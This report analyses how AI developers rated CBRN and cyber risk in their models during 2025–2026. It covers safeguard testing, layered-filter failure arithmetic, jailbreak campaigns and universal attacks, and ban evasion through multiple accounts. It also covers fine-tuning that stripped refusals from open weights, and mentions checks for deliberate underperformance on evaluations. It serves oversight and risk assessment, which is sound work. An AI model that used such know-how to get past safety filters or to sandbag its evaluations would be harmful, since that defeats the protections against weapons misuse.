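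When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was also still building a trusted access programme that would give vetted institutions detailed answers on dual-use biology, but no help with weaponisation. It later made specialist access a separate product line. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers of biosecurity tools.

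### A worked example of layered filters

OpenAI measured the training and the two filters separately. A filter's recall is the share of relevant material that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged material that is relevant.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts written by testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe answers (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
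| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Topic classifier | Material resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including some that an earlier version missed | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

A simple calculation shows how the layers might combine. On the testers' prompts, the model gave an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. The filters stop such an answer only if the classifier recognises it as biology and the monitor then recognises it as dangerous:

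0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

So the two filters together would catch about 80% of unsafe answers, less than either catches alone, because the monitor never sees what the classifier fails to pass on. The share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer and get it past both filters is then:

0.121 × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.024

About 2.4% of the hardest prompts would succeed. For the prompts that resemble real traffic, the same sum gives about 0.6%.

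Neither figure estimates how often the real system fails. Multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently, and they probably do not. A prompt that disguises a biological question may get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason. But an answer full of laboratory detail is easy to recognise as biology, so the classifier may do better than 96% on the answers that matter most. Even if all three rates applied to the same prompts, the true figure could be anything from zero, if the filters caught every unsafe answer, to 12.1%, if they missed every one.

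The rates also come from different sets of prompts, since OpenAI tested the classifier on ordinary material and the monitor on deliberately hard cases. OpenAI did not report how the filters performed on the answers the model got wrong. The system also checks a conversation at several points, so it has more than one chance to catch a problem.

A per-prompt average also doesn't account for repeated attempts. Someone who tried a hundred independent prompts, each with a 2.4% chance of success, would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than isolated successes, and it relied on bans to limit repeated attempts.

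### Outside attacks and the novice trial

Testers found many weaknesses in early versions of ChatGPT agent. Sixteen experienced testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which got past every layer of safeguards. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. But it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly.

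The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did the most extensive testing. It could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's content policy, which an ordinary attacker cannot. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, mostly on o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The patches show that the process of finding and fixing attacks worked, but OpenAI published no test of the final system by the institute, so the results don't show how long it would take to find another attack.

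OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous agents, one using search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it.

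OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The results are good evidence against an effect of that size but do not rule out a smaller one. Given the published margins of error, the agent could have raised the first average by as much as 15 percentage points or slightly lowered it.

The trial also matches the threat model poorly. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months, yet it cited these one-hour quizzes as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous help gradually. Because the participants used the guarded product, the trial did not test whether the underlying model had reached High. OpenAI reported no trial in which novices used the helpful-only version, whereas Anthropic had reported one for Claude Opus 4.

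To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its review process, and staff banned every active tester. This suggests the process can catch people who attack openly and often. Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that bans would deter a real attacker, who could use several accounts.

### Load-bearing safeguards and an unclear security standard

Stein-Perlman saw the launch as the first time safety depended on OpenAI's safeguards, because the company no longer argued that a release was safe on the grounds that the model had limited ability in biology. Stein-Perlman considered the protections against misuse moderately robust and thought the weakest assumption was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system.

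Stein-Perlman was more critical on security, for which OpenAI's framework also sets a High standard. The system card has only a short passage on protecting the model's weights. It lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but OpenAI did not state that these controls met its High standard. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards", and Stein-Perlman pointed out that this might not include security.

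OpenAI probably believed that it met the standard, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged. But the standard is so loosely worded that outsiders would have found it almost impossible to disprove even a clear claim that OpenAI had met it.

### GPT-5 and the case for readiness

Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, a system that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence but for a different reason. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as still on the cusp of the threshold and says the company treated it as High mainly "to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

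The test results show why OpenAI did not lean on cumulative gains again. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

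On OpenAI's own tests, o3 still scored highest on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent scored highest on faulty protocols. The new model scored highest on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, but beat o3 by only one percentage point.

Readiness is a sensible reason to keep safeguards on. OpenAI expected to update the model, and adding filters after an update had made it more dangerous would be too late. But this reason does not depend on any finding about the current model, and a company could give it for almost any strong model. By August, then, a High label from OpenAI was better evidence of the company's plans than of what it had detected.

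OpenAI largely reused ChatGPT agent's safeguards, including its filters, which it did not test again. It changed the training, replacing plain refusals with "safe completions", answers meant to give as much help as possible without dangerous detail. The model gave safe answers to 92.1% of the testers' hard prompts, a better result than ChatGPT agent's, and to 95.7% of prompts resembling real traffic, which was slightly worse.

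GPT-5 was also the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, the service that lets other companies build products on its models. When a developer's customer asks a dangerous question through the API, OpenAI may see only the developer's account. OpenAI therefore introduced an identifier for end users. If harmful requests kept coming and the developer declined to use the identifier, OpenAI could cut off the developer's access. It could also withhold an answer until the monitor had checked it, or require developers to prove their identity.

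Outside testers again had some success with jailbreaks. Nineteen people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours attacking the API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained practically useful information and said the monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger campaign run by the security company Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts produced a high-quality jailbreak report. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

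The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. This is plausible for someone who finds an attack by trial and error, but less so for someone who receives a finished one.

### Why gpt-oss stayed below High

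Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train away the refusals or train the model for harmful uses, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed the main danger.

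OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained private copies to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology or hacking. This test is more demanding than the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses bad requests.

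The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other internal tests. The hacking copy also scored below o3. Since OpenAI had rated o3 below High, the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below High too, even after this training.

Wallace and colleagues found that the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's four sets of biology questions. According to the OpenAI model card, SecureBio also ran longer tasks and attacked the model by hand, and it rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth over the whole assessment.

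The conclusion therefore depends on o3's own disputed rating. It also seems inconsistent with the decision on GPT-5. On SecureBio's questions, o3, gpt-5-thinking and the modified gpt-oss performed similarly, yet OpenAI treated only gpt-5-thinking as High. The difference is defensible, because the modified gpt-oss did worse on protocol debugging, it cannot read images, and OpenAI would not be updating downloaded copies, so the readiness argument does not directly apply. But OpenAI also had much more to lose by treating gpt-oss as High. That would probably have meant not releasing the model, whereas treating GPT-5 as High meant running filters OpenAI had already built.

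OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same extra training, so their comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

This is a reasonable way to judge the effect of one release, but it is the step-by-step comparison OpenAI had warned against in July. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of open releases could reach High this way, and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

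OpenAI let outsiders review the method in more detail than it had for its earlier ratings. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, submitted 17 of the 22 (METR, 2025). Among other things, it asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds before testing, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

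That gap matters for every classification OpenAI made that summer. Even METR, an outside reviewer with access to unpublished material, had to guess at the rule for classifying a model as High. It noticed that o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the faulty-protocol test, and inferred that this test might be especially important.

In its review, METR considered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one comparison with a confidential draft, but did not change its conclusions.

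### Why hosted safeguards do not protect released weights

Most of the protections on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 work only because OpenAI runs the models on its own computers. Someone who downloads gpt-oss can use it without filters or bans, just as someone who stole the weights of a closed model could. OpenAI cannot monitor those conversations for misuse or fix new jailbreaks in copies that people already have. A trusted access programme would also serve no purpose, because anyone can download the same model.

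The released weights include the effects of refusal training, but when Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, it refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

OpenAI also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological material from its training data and roughly halving some biology datasets. This protection would be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it had never learned. But Wallace and colleagues found no clear sign that halving the data had worked. After similar training to stop them from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount.

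The case for an open-weight release therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI could no longer make that argument for ChatGPT agent. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Safe releases would then probably require new techniques, they thought, such as ways to make models resist harmful retraining, as well as stronger defences outside AI against biological threats.

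## Google DeepMind's alerts and developers that declared nothing, 2025

On 1 August 2025, days before OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but it did not yet know whether the model had also reached the CCL. By November, Google had concluded that it had not. Some other developers released strong models that year without declaring that the models had reached any threshold or alert.

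### How an alert differs from a crossing

Google sets its alert thresholds below the CCLs to cover the models it builds between rounds of tests. By the reasoning in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the gap has to be at least as large as the progress the company expects in that time:

CCL − alert threshold ≥ rate of progress × time between tests

For example, if scores rose by three points a month and Google tested every four months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 12 points below the CCL. The method assumes fairly smooth progress, so Google also runs tests when a model seems to be an exceptional jump in capability.

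A model that triggers an alert may or may not have reached the CCL. Under the current version of the framework, Google's response plan may include resetting the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. That is reasonable when the threshold was too low, but it means that an alert does not always lead to new safeguards.

### The cybersecurity alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

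Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the report weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). People were therefore already using the model when Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, the critical capability level (CCL) for helping people carry out high-impact cyberattacks.

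Google used two sets of hacking challenges. One tested whether the model could attack systems on its own, and the other, the "key skills" benchmark, covered abilities such as reconnaissance and staying hidden.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack, medium | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Test retired |
| Autonomous attack, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Test retired |
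| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Full simulated attacks | Not yet in use | Not yet in use | 0 of 13 |
| Cyber uplift status | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| CBRN status | CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL undecided | Alert not reached, under a new definition |

Google wrote that the alert suggested models "may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future". Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations. When it released an updated version in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests, got similar scores and again found the model below the CCL.

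In biology, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could lower barriers at several stages for an attacker with few resources, and helped somewhat more than an internet search. But the model did not consistently get anyone through the bottleneck stages. Google was confident that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold.

### Deep Think and the undecided case

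Within months, new test results gave reason to doubt that confidence. Deep Think differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models that Google ran a full set of tests, as its rule on exceptional jumps required. Google found that the model had enough knowledge of certain CBRN scenarios, and certain stages within them, to be considered at the alert threshold. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company needed "further study" to decide whether the model had reached the CCL.

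The finding rested more on expert judgement than on test scores. Deep Think beat the previous best Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark, but Google uses such tests mainly to rule danger out, because the knowledge they cover is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Experts also asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Its answers were often more detailed than its predecessors' and sometimes more accurate, and in some areas they were potentially actionable. Google did not run its own open-ended chemistry assessment, though its outside testers covered the subject. Google also had experts probe the model in depth, and it withheld the threat models to prevent misuse.

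Google responded with what it called a precautionary approach. It added measures to stop dangerous answers, monitored use for flagrant abuse, restricted or disabled abusive accounts and had testers attack the safeguards. Google argued in an internal safety case that these steps dealt with the risks it had found. It said its security already met the RAND level its framework recommended for this CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model was at first available only to Google AI Ultra subscribers, with a limited number of requests a day. The article also said the model had crossed "a critical threshold", which confuses the alert with the CCL.

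This was in effect a precautionary designation. Google later acknowledged that it initially could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL. Anthropic had said nearly the same about Claude Opus 4 and its own threshold. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework did not require stricter safeguards in that case, but Google added them anyway.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the new definition

In November, Google wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think, but it did not describe the analysis. The definition of the CCL had changed in the meantime, and Google did not make clear which version it had used.

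Google had published version 3 of its framework in September. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. The old CBRN level concerned significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one also covers actors with medium resources, but the help has to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. A model could greatly increase an actor's ability and still add little expected harm if few people would try to use it or if most would fail for other reasons.

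Under this definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although the older Deep Think had reached the previous one. The newer model scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench, especially on planning molecular cloning, and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. The change in status is therefore probably due more to the new definition than to any difference between the models. Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert threshold.

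A good argument for the new yardstick is that safeguards are meant to prevent harm, and an alert based on knowledge alone will go off for models that make little practical difference. Google's other evidence also suggested limited danger. Experts found the model's answers accurate but not very novel, and short on the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. The main benefit was saving time. Outside testers thought the model might save technically trained users time, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Another outside assessment rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

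But expected harm is much harder to estimate than a test score, and Google called its own estimates highly uncertain because there are so few historical cases. Outsiders could have compared benchmark results from one model to the next, but they would find it far harder to check a judgement about how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm it would cause. Google kept its CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so users probably noticed little difference.

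In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, so the test could measure little further progress. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, from scouting a network to breaking into more machines. The model finished none of them, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL.

The new challenges are more realistic, but they do not quite measure uplift, which is what the CCL is about. A model that cannot finish an attack alone might still save a skilled person a lot of work on the parts it can do. Google uses automation of the separate skills as its proxy for uplift, and by that measure the model had improved a great deal. Google's decision relied on preliminary results from a test in which partial help would not show up as a completed attack.

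The report also states that if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. This brings its practice closer to Anthropic's May 2025 policy.

### Tracked Capability Levels and Gemini 4

In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs. Unlike an alert threshold, a TCL marks an ability that Google considers risky in itself, though less so than one at a CCL. A model that reaches a TCL needs mitigations and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not the supplementary safety case that a CCL requires.

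The CBRN versions of the two levels differ by a single word, with the TCL covering "significant" harm and the CCL "severe" harm. An analyst at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the earlier trigger in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but objected that Google had not explained how to tell the two apart. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict which level a given test result would trigger. The TCL may partly offset the September change, which had tied Google's only formal CBRN level to severe expected harm.

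Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for dangerous misuse capabilities by adding protections against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The GovAI analyst thought this was the right direction but criticised a new governance section for not specifying who can block a release.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company's models had not reached the critical threshold. If one did and Google lacked appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching", she said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. This is firmer than the 2025 framework, under which the response "may involve" putting a deployment on hold. According to the same article, Google was widening access for trusted researchers and biosecurity partners, and it classes such access as a low-risk restricted release. The framework lets Google skip the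 full capability assessment for such releases.

The model cards since Gemini 3 Pro have continued the pattern in cybersecurity. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. King's statement does not settle the status of Gemini 4 Argon, which was released three months later, in the autumn of 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first gave the model to vetted cyber defenders. Google opened it to everyone about two weeks later.

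Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the CCL and the new TCL for CBRN. It also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which the CBRN part of the Gemini 3 Pro report did not address. A separate chapter examines how well the misuse safeguards resist jailbreaks, including in chemistry and biology.

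### Developers that triggered nothing

xAI, the company behind Grok, came closest to reporting a dangerous result without attaching a level to it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives biology scores above expert baselines and identifies biology as the area of highest concern. xAI put safeguards in place, though it had run no radiological or nuclear tests. The card carries a date of 20 August, and Grok 4 had been available since July.

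A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described tests of dual-use capability on a nearly final version of the model, which xAI had trained to refuse requests that would lower the barriers to making CBRN weapons. Despite these tests and this training, xAI did not declare in 2025 that any model had reached, or might have reached, a level at which stricter safeguards became mandatory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes how, by April 2026, the company was assessing CBRN, cyberattack and manipulation separately under a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

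The evidence about other developers is less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies in July. It credited Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Google with a moderately detailed account for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. Meta wrote in its model card for Llama 4 that it had used expert-designed evaluations to check whether the model could help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no scores. The comparison did not cover Alibaba or Mistral.

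A model without a published test was not necessarily dangerous. R1 was clearly weaker overall than the leading closed models, scoring 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 83.3% for o3. But its weights were public, so the developer could not have added safeguards to downloaded copies later. The same was true of gpt-oss.

Outside testers have since filled part of this gap. When SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it compared them with closed models and leading open-weight models on the same biology questions. Such comparisons measure a model's ability whether or not its developer cooperates, but they do not show what the developer knew when it released the model.

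### Similar models under different statuses

Users could choose among several strong models in the middle of 2025, and the official status of those models varied widely.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Status in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | CCL not reached |
| o3 | April | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Grok 4 | July | No level declared |
| ChatGPT agent | July | High as a precaution |
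| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August | Alert reached, CCL undecided |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | Below High, with public weights |

These differences in status do not closely match differences in ability. They reflect where each company put the burden of proof at least as much as what its model could do. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4, which had the stricter status. Grok 4 beat both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a broad exam of expert knowledge (25.4%, against 20.3% and 21.6%) and on a coding benchmark. Neither of these two tests measures help with weapons, and one virology exam is not a full assessment. An uplift trial like Anthropic's would allow a much better comparison, but nobody had published one for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

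A model's declared status also did not reliably indicate how well it was protected. OpenAI monitored o3 for dangerous biology answers although it was not required to, and xAI had safeguards on Grok 4, but a capable user could remove all of gpt-oss's protections by training it further.

This matters because someone refused by one model can try another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined novice has a 1% chance of success using only the internet, 1.8% using a less protected model, and 2% using the strongest model without safeguards. Perfect safeguards on the strongest model would lower the novice's chance from 2% to 1.8%, removing only a fifth of the percentage point that the model had added over the internet alone.

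In the same example, if the developer of the second model then added equally good safeguards, it would reduce the chance far more, from 1.8% to 1%, provided there was no third model to turn to. The first company to act takes on the burden of safeguards for a modest reduction in risk. Most of the benefit comes when the last company follows, which may never happen if the remaining alternative is a downloadable model.

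Anthropic's safeguards had some value even while o3 was on the market. The strongest model usually pulls ahead of the alternatives, and safeguards already built and tested will matter more once it does. An attacker may also not know which model is both useful and poorly guarded. OpenAI and Google added comparable protections within about ten weeks of Anthropic's launch. Each cited its own test results rather than Anthropic's example, but the additions reduced the number of strong hosted models without such protections.

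Google's current framework allows it to consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk. This is correct for a single release, but as a general rule it would let two companies with equally dangerous models each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to strengthen their own. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixed baselines limited this problem, though both companies had kept the option of relaxing their safeguards if a rival did not match them.

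## Later evidence on the models and their safeguards, mid-2025 to 2026

In July 2026, fourteen months after it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the biological threshold. By then, researchers had tested novices in a laboratory and found that mid-2025 models helped them less than benchmark scores had suggested. The safeguards had held up fairly well against the attacks Anthropic knew about, but the company had left its biology classifiers off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months without noticing.

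### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of the trial's senior authors explained in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that Active Site ran it because models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic had said it was sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

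*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

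The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus represent the core steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three tasks as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

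Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no help from AI on its main measure, but AI's true effect could be anything from greatly reducing the completion rate to more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI on work this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

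Most other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this was one of many comparisons, and leaving out dropouts can bias a randomised trial. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

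Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues later fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

The participants' experience is consistent with AI having a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, errors that a novice would find hard to notice. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light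 users.

### What the trial implies for the 2025 thresholds

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with little training, the group this trial tested in a laboratory. Anthropic's 2025 limit for acceptable risk was a 2.8-fold improvement, based on an analysis of real-world uplift. Both intervals in the laboratory trial have an upper end of 2.62, so taken literally, the results put the mid-2025 models within that limit.

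This is probably the best published evidence that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic's threshold concerns the whole process of obtaining a weapon, while Hong and colleagues measured separate laboratory tasks. Participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas Anthropic assumes an attacker has up to a year. On the other hand, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and Ho and Berg had warned that such conditions could exaggerate a model's help. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

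A ratio can also fail to show whether AI lets people do things that they could not otherwise do at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was not much troubled by a gain of 1.42 times and worried more about this possibility. The trial cannot show whether any of the four people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it.

A large gain in laboratory skill might raise the real danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

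The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI will help experts sooner and that help matters more. This is a fair criticism of relying only on the 2025 thresholds, which are about novices, and Anthropic's later category for novel weapons partly answers it. It does not affect whether a model had crossed those thresholds.

The result also came too late to guide the decisions it concerned. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

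### How Anthropic left the question about Opus 4 open

Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a regular assessment covering all its models, in the same month. It wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk" from Opus 4 and its successors. Repeating the same tests would not have resolved this uncertainty, because Anthropic did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and the tests could only approximate the dangerous work.

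So Anthropic neither confirmed nor withdrew the provisional finding. Instead, it adopted a simpler rule that any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4 gets ASL-3 safeguards. Automated tests are enough for that comparison. Anthropic reserved its expensive human trials for weaker models, where the results could still decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3.

This was a reasonable use of a testing budget, since Anthropic was not going to remove the safeguards from its best models. But it meant the company stopped collecting the evidence most likely to answer the original question. In February 2026, Anthropic still relied on the planning trial with Opus 4 in its table of results for Opus 4.6, because it had not run another.

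The rule is also least convincing just below the cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic kept at ASL-2, scored 0.76 on one of the long virology tasks, compared with 0.83 for Opus 4. Originally, only a score below 0.50 counted as ruling the danger out.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic divided chemical and biological weapons risks into two categories. CB-1 covers known weapons and is worded much like CBRN-3. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could be far worse than past pandemics. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis because they depend more on scarce materials than on knowledge, though it continued to work with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

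| Test | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Best result under ASL-3, February 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.802 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.72 | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.872 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (experts: 22.1%) | Above experts | 48.3% | 59% |
| Planning trial with novices | 2.53× | No new trial | No new trial |

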